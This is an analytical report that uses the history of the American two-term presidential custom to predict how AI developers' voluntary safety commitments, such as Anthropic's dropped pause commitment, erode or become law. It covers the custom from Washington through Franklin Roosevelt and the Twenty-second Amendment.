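# The two-term presidential custom as a precedent for AI developers' abandoned self-restraints

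## The question and what the comparison would predict

The two-term custom was an unwritten rule that American presidents left office after two four-year terms. George Washington declined to seek a third term in 1796. Later presidents followed his example, and the few who wanted a third term failed to get one, until voters elected Franklin Roosevelt to his third in 1940. Congress and the states then wrote the limit into the Constitution with the Twenty-second Amendment, ratified in 1951.

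Companies that build artificial intelligence have also set limits on themselves that no court could enforce. In September 2023 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a policy promising to pause work on a model if the necessary safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version without that promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this the most significant change the policy has undergone.

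This report asks whether the history of the two-term presidential custom helps predict how AI developers' voluntary restraints erode, and whether legislators can turn such restraints into law. The argument that it does is by analogy. Neither restraint carried a legal penalty, and each bound a powerful actor with reasons to abandon it, so the AI restraints may follow the same course as the custom. *The Weight of Precedent* (Goldstein and Schumock, 2024) comes closest to linking the two subjects, suggesting that its mathematical model of the two-term custom could extend to the leaders of organisations. Its cases are all political, though, and the step from presidents to AI companies needs its own defence.

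### Terms

A custom, which constitutional lawyers call a convention, is an unwritten rule that people in office or in an industry treat as binding although no court enforces it. The British jurist A. V. Dicey made the idea well known in the nineteenth century by separating the rules that courts enforce from the "constitutional morality" that guides how officials use their lawful powers. Whittington notes in *The Status of Unwritten Constitutional Conventions in the United States* (2013) that Dicey gave the two-term presidency as an American example.

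A self-restraint is a limit that an actor sets on its own conduct without being legally required to, such as a company's promise to hold back a product. It can become a custom if others copy it and come to expect it of one another. Washington's retirement after two terms became a custom in this way, but it is much less clear that any AI developer's promise has.

A sanction is any cost that others impose for breaking a rule. It is legal if a court or regulator imposes it, and political or reputational if it comes from voters, parties, customers or staff. The two-term custom had only political sanctions. When presidents before Roosevelt sought a third term, their own parties refused to nominate them, according to Satta (2025), in *Why does the U.S. have presidential term limits?*

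A breach is an act that the custom or promise forbade while it stood, such as Franklin Roosevelt's third term. Rewriting a promise before acting against it is a revision. Anthropic (2026) presents its change as a revision, saying it chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels" of capability, where the hardest requirements would have applied. Not all critics accept that this settles the matter, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks how far the company broke promises by changing the document. Presidential history has no close parallel, because no president had the authority to rewrite the custom for himself. A president could at most reinterpret it, as Theodore Roosevelt did when he ran again in 1912 after a term out of office and held that the custom covered only consecutive terms.

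Codification turns a custom or a voluntary promise into a written legal rule. In *Codifying Constitutional Norms*, the law professor Gould (2021) calls the two-term presidency "a paradigmatic codified constitutional norm", using "norm" to mean a custom. Codification can take the form of a constitutional amendment, a statute or an agency's regulation. In the United States it also matters who codifies, because a federal rule can override state laws on the same subject (preemption).

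An exception clause states when a restraint no longer applies, such as during an emergency or in response to a rival's conduct. The Twenty-second Amendment has a modest one. A vice president who serves two years or less of another president's term may still be elected twice, so the most anyone can normally serve is ten years.

### How a developer's promise works

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three have published a safety framework, which sets out how the company will test for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy.

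The early frameworks rested on if-then commitments, under which a developer must have safeguard Y in place if a test shows that a model has capability X. If Y is not ready, a pause commitment obliges the developer to stop training or releasing models until it is. In an example from the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), capability X is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that he would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Safeguard Y requires the developer to offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and to store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or even store the model, which in practice means pausing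 further development when warning signs appear.

The hard part is finding out whether X is true. The ideal experiment would ask novices to make a weapon with the model's help and compare them with a control group, but nobody can run it. Developers mostly use easier tests instead, such as questions in biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on an easy test probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that does well may or may not have it. Anthropic reports that its models passed most of the quick tests for biological risks, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either.

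The two histories differ in how easy a breach is to see. The whole country knew in November 1940 that Roosevelt had won a third term, but even an AI developer may be unsure whether it has crossed its own threshold, which makes a breach harder to see and punish.

### Five predictions

If the analogy holds, the presidential history should produce expectations about AI developers that events could contradict. It suggests five.

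1. A restraint without a legal sanction lasts until a strong actor gains more by leaving it than by keeping it. Whittington describes a view of constitutions on which limits survive only while political actors find them in their interest. Strength matters because a strong actor can absorb the sanction. The jurist James Bradley Thayer saw this before it happened, suggesting in a book of 1908 that voters would gladly keep re-electing a president who was "good enough". In Goldstein and Schumock's model the president's party does the enforcing, and it is tempted to look away because it too profits from winning. Among AI developers the temptation comes from rivals. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that spending on safety is a cost that competitors can undercut, and an Anthropic executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*,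 saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The trouble with this prediction is that it can easily become circular, since after any departure one can say that the actor must have gained from it. A proper test needs evidence of the gains and the likely sanctions from before the decision. A restraint that survived although leaving would plainly have paid would count against the prediction.

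2. The breach is justified by an exception that the restraint's own supporters had allowed. Presidents and their supporters had been looking for exceptions long before 1940. Whittington cites Herbert Horwill, who observed in 1925 that they had tried to discount partial terms and interrupted ones. An emergency is a more dangerous exception, because the person whom the rule binds may be the one who declares it. During the debates on the Twenty-second Amendment a Wisconsin state senator, Ernest Heden, warned that a president might "create emergencies himself", as Just Security's *No Indispensable Man* recounts. The counterpart in a safety framework would be a clause that frees the developer if a competitor goes ahead without safeguards. Dates decide this test. The exception has to appear in the supporters' own words before the breach, and an excuse that nobody had offered until afterwards counts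 against the prediction.

3. One successful breach ends the restraint for others. Much depends on "successful". Goldstein and Schumock call an attempt to break a custom a transgression, and reserve "violation" for the case where the expectation of compliance has disappeared. On that definition the prediction is true by wording alone. It is fairer to call a breach successful when the actor does the forbidden thing and keeps the benefit, and then to watch what others do. The political record looks mixed. Of the seven customs that Goldstein and Schumock list, they class informal term limits as violated, four others as transgressed but not necessarily destroyed, and two as intact. Presidential electors, who by custom vote for the candidate their state chose, are a useful counterexample. Whittington tells of Roger MacBride, who in 1972 abandoned Richard Nixon for the Libertarian ticket and was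 himself the Libertarian candidate four years later. The custom survived him. For AI developers *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* expects the opposite, since a company that weakens its standards gives the others a market incentive to follow. The prediction fails if rivals kept comparable promises after February 2026.

4. The breach leads to codification once its opponents hold power. Gould's examples support this only in part. Congress answered Roosevelt with the amendment and Nixon with statutes on presidential records, withheld spending and the privacy of tax returns. The many proposals that answered Donald Trump's first term had produced no law by the time Gould wrote in 2021. He explains the difference largely by the many points at which an American bill can die, which let the party of the person who broke the custom block a remedy. With AI there is also a problem of sequence.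 Anthropic's announcement of February 2026 already mentions laws in California and New York, and a European code of practice, as examples of governments starting to require published safety frameworks. The removal of its pause commitment cannot have caused rules that came first. What remains open is whether it led to new ones, and whether any of them requires a pause.

5. The written rule is narrower than the custom. The Twenty-second Amendment bars a person from being "elected" more than twice, while the custom concerned how long a president served. A former two-term president who returned through the line of succession would not have won a third election, and *The Twice and Future President Revisited* takes up such "constitutional end runs". Gould sees a general hazard in this: writing down part of a custom may seem to license whatever the text leaves out. But the amendment is also wider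 than the custom in some respects. It counts terms that do not follow one another, which Theodore Roosevelt had thought exempt, and it makes no allowance for war or economic collapse. So "narrower" has to mean narrower in some stated respect. For AI the obvious one is the distance between a law that makes a company publish a framework and a promise that made it stop.

### The limits of a single case

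The presidential history gives little support to any of the five predictions, because they were drawn from it. Roosevelt won his third term after a depression, during a world war and with great personal popularity, and the episode doesn't show which of these the breach required. The choice of case also adds a bias, because the two-term custom comes to mind as a precedent only because someone broke it and Congress then codified it. Customs that nobody broke, or that faded without any law, are less memorable.

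The custom's 144-year life is also weaker evidence than it looks. Gould cites earlier work noting that few presidents of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries completed a second term, so only a few were in a position to challenge the custom. He also observes that a custom's strength is hard to measure before someone violates it. The amendment came eleven years after the 1940 election breached the custom, too soon to show whether later presidents would have regularly served third terms.

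The two settings also differ. The presidential custom applied to one person at a time, whereas several AI developers make promises while competing with one another. A developer also writes its own framework and can rewrite it, while a president inherited the custom from his predecessors. Gould warns that even analogies between codifying customs and other kinds of legal codification "can obscure more than they reveal", and the presidency and a private company are less alike than the things he was comparing.

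Other evidence can make up for some of this. Formal models and experiments isolate the effect of removing a penalty, but only in simplified settings. Histories of other restraints show how often a breach spreads or produces a law, provided that they include restraints that held. For the developers, dated versions of a framework show whether an exception existed before the company relied on it, and audits can show whether the company did what the framework required. Statutes allow a direct comparison between what legislators made compulsory and what companies had once promised. A single developer that keeps its pause commitment after a rival has profitably dropped one would refute the claim that one breach ends the restraint for everyone, while a second case that fits the presidential pattern would add only limited support for the predictions.

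## The two-term custom before 1940

For almost 150 years no president served more than two terms, although no court could have enforced that limit. At least two former presidents did try to win a third. Scheinman's *The First President Gives Notice* calls Washington's decision an informal precedent that "largely held", but others omit that qualification. The historian Doris Kearns Goodwin wrote in 1994 that since Washington no man had even tried to win the presidency more than twice, a claim that *The Twice and Future President* (Peabody and Gant, 1999) quotes and disputes. The custom's usefulness as a precedent depends on how often someone with a real chance of a third term wanted one, and on what stopped him.

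### The Convention and Washington

The delegates to the Constitutional Convention of 1787 debated presidential term limits at length and decided against them. Several states had already barred their governors from re-election. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, nobody could preside over Congress for more than one year in three. Edmund Randolph of Virginia proposed that Congress choose a president for a single term. The delegates then took at least sixty votes on how long the president should serve, who should choose him and whether he could serve again.

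In July the delegates approved a single seven-year term for a president chosen by Congress. They ruled out a second term because a president who needed Congress to re-elect him might do whatever Congress wanted. In September they removed that worry by giving the choice to an electoral college, and they settled on four-year terms with no limit on how many a president could serve.

Gouverneur Morris, a Pennsylvania delegate, also objected to a limit because he thought a president who could not be re-elected would stop caring about public esteem and start enriching himself and his friends. He doubted, too, that a limit would survive a crisis, when the abilities of a favourite leader "will prevail over respect for the forms of the Constitution". The ratifying conventions of Virginia, New York and North Carolina still asked for an amendment limiting presidents to two terms, but did not get one.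 Edward Corwin, a leading scholar of the presidency, believed that the delegates preferred unlimited re-election in good part because they expected Washington to take the office and keep it indefinitely.

Washington had presided over the Convention and agreed with its decision not to limit presidential terms. In *Letter from George Washington to Marquis de LaFayette (1788)*, he wrote that he differed widely from Lafayette and Thomas Jefferson on the need for rotation in the presidency. He saw no danger that a president could keep himself in office by intrigue unless public morals had already collapsed. By then, he thought, a limit would be useless, because a people unfit to govern itself would end up with a master anyway. He could see "no propriety in precluding ourselves from the services of any man" whom everyone thought the most capable in a great emergency.

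Washington's retirement in 1796 doesn't show that he had changed his mind. Peabody and Gant found little evidence that he wanted a limit for anyone but himself, and the historians they cite agree that he was tired and wanted to go home to Mount Vernon. The best evidence to the contrary is a farewell address James Madison drafted for him in 1792, when he was thinking of leaving after one term. It praised "an early example of rotation" in so high an office. But Washington stayed on, never delivered the draft, and left the passage out of the address he published four years later.

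In 1799 Governor Jonathan Trumbull of Connecticut pressed Washington to stand again. Washington's reply, which a senator read aloud in the debate printed in the Congressional Record (1928), was about party politics and did not mention a two-term rule. He wrote that he would not win a single vote from the other side and that his opponents would accuse him of concealed ambition and "dotage and imbecility".

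### Jefferson's hope for a habit

Jefferson turned Washington's example of leaving after eight years into a principle. He had at first wanted a single seven-year term, but by 1805 he had decided that eight years, with a chance to remove the president after four, came close to what he wanted. In *To John Taylor Washington, Jan. 6, 1805*, he explained his fear that affection would keep a man in office after he became "a dotard". Re-election for life would become normal, and election for life would follow. Jefferson meant to leave after eight years too, and he expected that "a few more precedents" would put "the obstacle of habit" in the way of any president who tried to stay longer. He thought this might eventually lead to a constitutional amendment.

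Jefferson told Taylor he would accept another term only if the country were so divided about a successor that a monarchist might get in, which he called impossible. He had meant to announce his decision publicly, but friends talked him out of it because they thought it best not to rule out his continuing "in defiance of all circumstances". The custom's chief author thus began by keeping his intention semi-private, partly so that he could change his mind. Two years later he was firmer. When the Vermont legislature wanted him to stand again, he warned in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to the Legislature of Vermont (1807)* that without a limit "fixed by the Constitution, or supplied by practice" the office would in fact become one for life.

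James Madison, James Monroe and Andrew Jackson each left after two terms, adding to the precedent. James Buchanan, then a member of Congress, called the principle as sacred as if it were written in the Constitution. None of the three presidents tested the custom much, however. Peabody and Gant found no evidence that Monroe considered another run, and Jackson repeatedly asked Congress for an amendment limiting presidents to one term.

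Jefferson's guess about an amendment was much less accurate. In 1803 Congress rejected a limit of two successive terms and three overall. The Senate passed two-term measures in 1824 and 1826, but the House supported neither. Members introduced 270 proposals to limit presidential terms between 1789 and 1947, but no such amendment passed both houses until 1947, after the custom had been broken.

### Grant

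For about forty years after Jackson, no president completed two terms, so none was in a position to test the custom. Ulysses Grant, who had commanded the Union armies in the Civil War, won his second term in 1872. Some of his Republican allies were soon talking about a third, and Grant said nothing. In the congressional elections of 1874, his party lost 94 seats in the House. History News Network's *CRS Scholar* lists his silence among the causes, together with a weak economy, white southerners' resistance to Reconstruction and a run of scandals. We can't tell how many of those seats the party lost because of the third-term talk.

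Grant's own party objected more directly. In 1875 Republican conventions in nine states passed resolutions against a third term. Grant replied to the Pennsylvania resolution in a letter, saying that he was not a candidate and would refuse a nomination unless circumstances made it "an imperative duty", which he thought unlikely. He also pointed out that the Constitution set no limit and suggested that changing presidents after eight years might sometimes be unfortunate.

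That December the House voted 234 to 18 for a resolution introduced by William Springer. It described retirement after two terms as part of the republican system "by universal concurrence", and any departure from the custom as "unwise, unpatriotic and fraught with peril to our free institutions". Half a century later Senator Robert La Follette Jr. told colleagues that some historians credited this vote with ending the Grant boom. That is doubtful, because Grant had already written his letter. The vote may have made his "imperative duty" exception harder to use, but any such effect was brief, since Illinois Republicans had endorsed him for 1880 by the summer of 1878.

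Some of Grant's supporters argued that four years out of office had made him eligible again. At the 1880 convention he led through 35 ballots, even though he was seeking a third term. On the 36th his opponents combined behind James Garfield, who had supported the Springer resolution five years earlier. Peabody and Gant cite the historian Earl Spangler's view that the custom survived because the convention refused to let the majority in each state's delegation cast all of that state's votes. Grant would probably have won the nomination if it had allowed this.

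### Theodore Roosevelt and Wilson

Theodore Roosevelt was vice president when an assassin killed William McKinley in September 1901, six months into McKinley's second term. Roosevelt served the remaining three and a half years and won the election of 1904. Soon afterwards he announced that he regarded the partial term as his first and would respect "the wise custom which limits the President to two terms", adding, "Under no circumstances will I be a candidate for or accept another nomination." He chose this strict reading himself, since no earlier president had faced the question of whether part of a dead predecessor's term counted.

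He kept the promise in 1908 and backed his friend William Howard Taft. By 1912 he believed that Taft had betrayed his policies, and he challenged him for the Republican nomination. He claimed that the custom covered only consecutive terms. He also now argued that 1904 had been his first election, so a victory in 1912 would be only his second, although he had counted the years he inherited from McKinley as a term when he made the promise.

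Taft made the custom part of his campaign. In a Boston speech quoted in Law & Liberty's *President Taft on "the Danger of a Third Presidential Term"*, he argued that if voters broke the limit once, there would be no reason to stop at three terms. "If he is necessary now to the Government, why not later?" he asked of Roosevelt. The Republican convention renominated Taft on the first ballot. Roosevelt ran anyway, for the new Progressive Party, and lost to the Democrat Woodrow Wilson.

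It is hard to say how much of this defeat was due to the custom. Republicans could have opposed Roosevelt because they liked the tradition or because they were loyal to a sitting president. Senator Samuel Shortridge of California, who had campaigned for Taft, insisted in 1928 that he had done so only because Taft was the party's regular nominee. Pat Harrison of Mississippi, a Democrat, answered that Republicans had made the two-term argument throughout their states. Voters' views of the custom were unclear too. The Republican vote split and Roosevelt finished ahead of Taft, so millions of people were willing to overlook both the custom and his pledge.

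Wilson is sometimes counted as a challenger to the custom. The Democrats' 1912 platform had promised to make presidents ineligible for re-election, but Wilson disowned the promise and won again in 1916. Some evidence suggests that he hoped for a third term, and he never said he was unwilling to serve one. But a stroke in 1919 had left him badly ill, he was unpopular, and the 1920 convention nominated someone else. The party would have had good reason to pass him over even if he had been finishing his first term.

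### Coolidge and the Senate

Calvin Coolidge, like Roosevelt, became president when his predecessor died. He served about nineteen months of Warren Harding's term and won a full term in 1924, so it was debatable whether the custom applied to him in 1928. The Twenty-second Amendment, adopted later, would have allowed him to run that year but would have barred Roosevelt in 1912. In August 1927 Coolidge gave reporters a one-sentence statement: "I do not choose to run for President in 1928." Some Republicans took this as a refusal and others as permission to draft him. In December he added that his decision would be respected, but some Republicans kept planning to draft him.

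La Follette, a progressive Republican from Wisconsin, responded with a Senate resolution that copied the House's words of 1875 almost exactly. The debate of 10 February 1928, preserved in the Congressional Record, shows that politicians disagreed about what the custom was twelve years before Franklin Roosevelt broke it. Thomas Heflin of Alabama considered it "as much a part of this Government as if it were written" in the Constitution, and feared that a single exception would remove the barriers for every later president. William Borah of Idaho also supported the resolution, but thought its wording too strong. He could imagine conditions in which it would be "wise and patriotic to disregard the tradition", and he did not want the tradition written into the Constitution.

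Most opponents accepted the custom but disliked the resolution. David Reed of Pennsylvania said the Senate had no more authority in the matter than an old ladies' sewing society. Wesley Jones of Washington thought it an insult to tell voters whom they could safely choose. If the danger was real, he said, the Senate should propose a constitutional amendment and let the people decide. John Blaine of Wisconsin gave the best reason for voting at all. He said that a tradition with no law behind it lasted only if presidents acted on it or public men kept restating it, and that the resolution would restate it.

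Simeon Fess of Ohio tried to amend the resolution to count only terms to which a president had been elected, which would have let Coolidge run again without breaking the custom. Heflin objected that under such a rule a vice president who succeeded early could serve almost twelve years, and the Senate rejected the amendment by 73 votes to 6. Hiram Bingham of Connecticut then proposed adding "except in a case of grave national emergency". The Senate rejected that as well, without a recorded vote. La Follette agreed to drop a clause praising Coolidge for observing the precedent, because Coolidge's friends would not concede that he had ruled out being drafted as the nominee. The resolution passed by 56 to 26.

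So neither the House in 1875 nor the Senate in 1928 wrote an emergency exception into its statement of the custom. Individuals had been proposing such exceptions since before the custom existed, which bears on the prediction that whoever breaks a restraint will rely on an exception its own supporters had allowed. The familiar examples support this prediction less than they seem to. Washington wrote of a "great emergency" while arguing against any limit, before he had held the office. Grant stood to benefit from his own exception for an "imperative duty." Jefferson did support the custom, but his exception covered only the threat of a monarchist. Borah is the clearest example. He believed in the custom, voted to affirm it, and said in the same debate that he would make exceptions for circumstances amounting to something like a national crisis. Reed, who voted against the resolution but wanted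 to keep the tradition, said much the same. By 1928, the emergency exception was respectable among the custom's supporters.

### How many real tests

Eight presidents before Franklin Roosevelt completed two terms. Including Theodore Roosevelt and Coolidge, whose cases depended on how terms were counted, ten men had been in a position to break the custom.

| President | First open election | What he did | What kept him from another term |
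|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 1796 | Retired | His own wish, before any custom existed |
| Jefferson | 1808 | Retired | His own principle |
| Madison | 1816 | Retired | No known attempt |
| Monroe | 1824 | Retired | No known attempt |
| Jackson | 1836 | Retired | No known attempt; he favoured a single term |
| Grant | 1876 | Declined, then sought the 1880 nomination | Opposition in his party; defeat on the 36th ballot |
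| Cleveland | 1896 | Did little to discourage talk of another nomination | His party chose someone else |
| T. Roosevelt | 1908 | Kept his pledge, then ran in 1912 | Defeat at the convention and in the election |
| Wilson | 1920 | Apparently hoped for a nomination | Illness and unpopularity |
| Coolidge | 1928 | Declined | His own decision |

A fair test needs a president who wanted a further term, had a realistic chance of it, and met opposition based at least partly on the custom. Grant in 1880 and Roosevelt in 1912 qualify. Grant's retreat in 1875 could be a third case if he would have run had his party not objected. Grover Cleveland and Wilson are doubtful cases because the custom was at most one of several obstacles. Coolidge's case is unclear: Borah said he would like to feel that respect for the tradition had entered into the president's decision, but admitted that he did not know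 and doubted that anyone ever would.

That leaves two or three tests of the custom in 144 years, all of them after 1870. Much of the apparent record comes from presidents who did not want a third term and from long stretches when no president was in a position to seek one. The historian David Kyvig, whom Peabody and Gant quote, writes that after Washington and Jefferson seven other re-elected presidents observed the custom "for one reason or another". Only six others finished two terms, so his seven must include Abraham Lincoln, McKinley or both. Assassins killed both men within months of their second inaugurations, before either could seek a third term.

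### Unwritten law or a run of circumstances

Peabody and Gant conclude from this history that presidents upheld the custom "somewhat contingently". They argue that Washington had not meant to start it and that even Jefferson would have broken it in one situation. Grant and Theodore Roosevelt were both ready to serve longer "had their political fortunes unfolded differently". Peabody and Gant also quote an earlier article by Paul and George Willis, who thought the tradition had led a "precarious life".

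Kyvig and Corwin give the more traditional account, in which Washington began the custom, Jefferson strengthened it and later presidents kept to it. The Democratic platform of 1896 put it most boldly, declaring it "the unwritten law of this Republic", resting on a hundred years of usage, that "no man should be eligible for a third term of the Presidential office". The platform was a political document, and it appeared while the Democrats' own president, Cleveland, was nearing the end of his second term and letting talk of another nomination continue. In 1912 the party promised voters a one-term presidency, but it ran Wilson again in 1916. Senator Peter Norbeck of South Dakota cited that promise in 1928 and asked whether Democrats would pay any more attention to the La Follette resolution.

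The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. Peabody and Gant are persuasive about why each president left. Very few left because a rule obliged them to, and Grant might have won his nomination under a different voting procedure. But a rule can exist even if most people who follow it have other reasons. The best evidence for this one is that the men who tried to get round it reinterpreted it instead of rejecting it, which they would have had little reason to do if nobody believed in it. Grant's supporters said that a gap of four years changed the count. Roosevelt called the custom wise and then redefined an elected term. In 1928, Fess wanted to insert the word "elective".

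The traditional account overstates how old and how firm the rule was. Before the 1870s, historians can observe only presidents who showed no sign of wanting a third term, so there is little evidence of whether a rule restrained them. From 1875 there is good evidence that most politicians accepted a rule, though they disputed its limits and many would have allowed an exception in an emergency. The Democrats of 1896 wanted it to be an "unwritten law", but most senators who spoke in 1928 held a view closer to Borah's, that it was a sound principle "under all ordinary circumstances".

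### Whether the custom had no sanction

No court could have stopped Grant or Roosevelt from seeking a third term, and the resolutions of 1875 and 1928 were not binding, but both men suffered politically for trying. "Without sanction" is therefore the wrong description of the custom. Grant lost a nomination he had led for 35 ballots. Roosevelt lost the nomination and then the election, and his opponents accused him of wanting to rule for life. In 1875, even the rumour of a third term turned Grant's own party against the idea in nine states.

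The people who imposed these penalties had other reasons to do so. Garfield's backers wanted a different nominee, Taft wanted to keep his job, and Democrats wanted to beat Republicans. The custom gave all of them a respectable argument for what they already wanted. Political sanctions are unreliable because they usually depend on somebody powerful having an interest in applying them.

Joseph Robinson of Arkansas, the Democratic leader in the Senate, argued in the 1928 debate that a president who wanted to be renominated could force it, because so many convention delegates held federal jobs or were friends and relatives of people who did. His example was evidently Taft, who had won the nomination in 1912 and then carried only two small states. If Robinson was right, a party could most easily refuse a third nomination to men who no longer controlled those jobs. Grant in 1880 and Roosevelt in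 1912 had both been out of office for more than three years when they sought one. Of the sitting presidents, Grant and Coolidge had declined to run and Wilson was too ill. Until 1940 no healthy president had tried to win a third nomination while in office, so nobody knew whether his party would refuse him.

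## Roosevelt's third term and the Twenty-second Amendment

In July 1940 the Democratic convention renominated Franklin Roosevelt for a third term on the first ballot, and in November he won 38 of the 48 states. Grant's party had stopped him at the convention and voters had stopped Theodore Roosevelt in the general election, but in 1940 neither the party nor the voters enforced the custom.

### The arranged draft

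Talk of a third term began soon after Roosevelt's re-election in 1936. He said in 1937 that his "great ambition" was to hand over his desk and chair on Inauguration Day, then mostly kept quiet. Peabody and Gant think his early denial and later silence drew attention away from the question until 1940. His interest in running apparently grew as Germany invaded Scandinavia and western Europe.

When the Democrats met, Roosevelt had still not said he was a candidate. He let the delegates pledged to him know they could vote for anyone they liked. They took this to mean he would accept a draft, a nomination that the party gives to someone who has not asked for it. The historian David Kyvig calls this "an elaborate charade of not running and only accepting a Democratic draft". The draft probably made it easier for him to break the custom, since opponents of a third term had always warned about ambitious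 men and Roosevelt could say he had not sought the job.

The result fits Senator Joseph Robinson's 1928 warning about delegates who owed the president their jobs. But Roosevelt was also very popular, so it's hard to tell how much the jobs mattered.

### The emergency and the polls

Roosevelt defended his decision by pointing to the war in Europe, which the United States had not yet joined, rather than by arguing that the custom was wrong. The Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Term Limits Amendment* (2025) quotes the phrase "overriding public danger" from his speech accepting the nomination. In his last speech of the campaign, he said that "a great storm raging now" was the true reason he wanted to stay.

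William Borah and other defenders of the custom had accepted an exception for a national crisis twelve years earlier. The case therefore fits the prediction that a breach will rely on an exception the restraint's own supporters had allowed. It's less clear that the emergency caused the breach. Peabody and Gant cite polling that shifted from a narrow majority for a two-term limit in the summer of 1936 to a narrow majority against it in the summer of 1937. The president was popular then and the country was at peace, with the war in Europe at least two years away.

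Those polls also provide evidence from before the decision about the likely size of the penalty, which a fair test of the first prediction needs. They suggest that it would be small. They can't show whether people had changed their minds about the rule or were only thinking of Roosevelt, who had just won a landslide.

Roosevelt's opponents tried to turn voters against him over the third term. The Republican platform of 1940 called for a constitutional amendment limiting presidential terms "to insure against the overthrow of our American system of government". Wendell Willkie, the Republican candidate, promised that, if elected, he would ask Congress to take up such an amendment before anything else. Pamphlets compared a thinly disguised Roosevelt with the leaders of the Axis powers. Three state legislatures passed resolutions for a limit before the election, and five more did so by 1943.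 In September and October 1940 a special Senate subcommittee held sixteen days of hearings on "the propriety of a third term", but Congress took no action.

Interest faded after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war. Roosevelt won a fourth term in 1944 with majorities in 36 states. He died 82 days into that term, in April 1945.

### What Gallup asked

Peabody and Gant collected seven Gallup polls from 1943 and 1944. In each, Gallup asked whether people would favour "adding a law to the constitution", but the wording of the limit varied.

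| Date | The law would prevent any president from | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April to 5 May 1943 | "serving more than two terms" in future | 47% | 46% | 7% |
| 29 April to 5 May 1943 | "being reelected in the future if he has already served two terms" | 45% | 48% | 6% |
| May 1943 | the same | 45% | 49% | 7% |
| November to December 1943 | the same | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| March 1944 | the same | 57% | 43% | not given |
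| June 1944 | the same | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| June 1944 | "being reelected after this year's election if he has already served two terms" | 62% | 32% | 6% |

Among people who gave an opinion on the repeated question, support rose from about 48% in May 1943 to 54% at the end of the year and 57% in both 1944 polls. The apparent drop from 57% in March 1944 to 54% in June is misleading because the March figures leave out people without an opinion.

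Americans thus still cared about the two-term limit after Roosevelt broke the custom. In June 1944 a majority favoured writing it into the Constitution, and five months later the country elected him again. Some voters must have wanted both the limit and Roosevelt. They could support an amendment in a poll without giving him up, but to enforce the custom they would have had to vote, during a war, for a candidate they liked less.

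The limit described in the last question in the table would have left Roosevelt free to run in 1944. It drew eight points more support than a limit without that exemption, which Gallup asked about in the same month. Differences between samples may account for part of the gap, but the gap suggests that some people opposed a limit mainly because they did not want it to apply to Roosevelt.

### Why Congress acted in 1947

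A constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in each house of Congress and approval by three-quarters of the states. The president has no formal role, so Roosevelt could not have vetoed a term limit. But Democrats controlled both houses throughout his presidency and had little reason to condemn their own president by proposing one. His death removed that difficulty. Republicans then won both houses in November 1946, for the first time in eighteen years, after promising a term limit in the campaign.

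The House moved very fast on the Twenty-second Amendment. Speaker Joseph Martin and Earl Michener, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, introduced it on 3 January 1947, the first day of the session. The committee sent its version to the full House on 5 February. The House debated it for two hours the next day, a limit that Democrats thought far too short for a change to the Constitution. A Democratic alternative, a single six-year term, failed on a voice vote, according to a contemporary news report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past.

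The House then approved the two-term limit by 285 votes to 121. (Voteview, a database of congressional votes, records 122 against.) All 238 Republicans present voted yes, as did 47 Democrats, 37 of them from the South.

The Senate passed a revised text on 12 March by 59 to 23, and no Republican voted against it. Accounts differ on how many Democrats voted for it. Republicans held 51 seats, so at least eight of the 59 votes came from Democrats. The National Constitution Center's *How the 22nd Amendment came into existence* counts nine votes from southern Democrats, a figure that excludes any northern Democrats who voted yes.

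The House accepted the Senate's text on 21 March by 81 votes to 29. Brown (1947), in *The Term of Office of the President*, called that vote "amazingly small" for such an important question. A member objected that too few representatives were present for a valid vote, but withdrew the objection. Congress had taken eleven weeks to pass the amendment.

### From "serve" to "elected"

The text changed several times in those weeks, and the early drafts would have prevented most of the later arguments about loopholes.

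| Version | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| House, as introduced | Nobody who had served in any part of two terms could "be chosen or serve as President" again | The committee reworded it |
| House, as passed | Anyone who had served "all, or portions, of any two terms" became ineligible to hold the office | The Senate replaced it |
| Senate Judiciary Committee | Anyone who had held or exercised the office for 365 days or more in each of two terms could not do so again | The Senate replaced it |
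| Warren Magnuson, 10 March | Nobody could win election more than twice | Senators objected to the gap it left |
| Magnuson, revised | Nobody could win election for more than two successive terms | Lost, 34 to 50 |
| Robert Taft, 12 March | Two elections, or one for anyone who had served over two years of another president's term | Became the amendment |

Magnuson, a Democrat from Washington state, wanted a sentence that ordinary people could understand. He also thought it unfair to penalise a vice president who had taken over because the president had died. Millard Tydings of Maryland, another Democrat, gave the example of a vice president who succeeded with a little over a year of the term left. Under the committee's version, he could be elected president only once, which would limit him to about five years in office.

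Opposing senators pointed out that Magnuson's wording went too far in the opposite direction. Bourke Hickenlooper of Iowa found it "peculiar" that someone who became president by accident could serve longer than anyone else. Taft, a Republican from Ohio, calculated that such a person might serve for eleven and a half years. Thomas Heflin had made much the same objection in 1928 to counting only elected terms. Taft settled the dispute by drawing the line at two years of another president's term, which set the maximum at ten years.

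Taft took his first clause, including the word "elected", from Magnuson. The senators who chose that word were arguing about vice presidents who had not yet won a presidential election, and they gave much less thought to former presidents who had won two.

The final text also exempted whoever was president when Congress proposed the amendment. That was Harry Truman, Roosevelt's successor, who was therefore free to run in both 1948 and 1952. Another clause allowed anyone in office when the states completed ratification to finish that term.

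### Four years in the states

Congress gave the states seven years to ratify the amendment. Eighteen did so in 1947, mostly within about two months of the vote in Congress, but only six more had by the end of 1950. Twelve followed in the first two months of 1951. Minnesota became the thirty-sixth and last state needed when its House of Representatives voted 80 to 43 to ratify on 27 February 1951. Five more states ratified later that year, with no legal effect.

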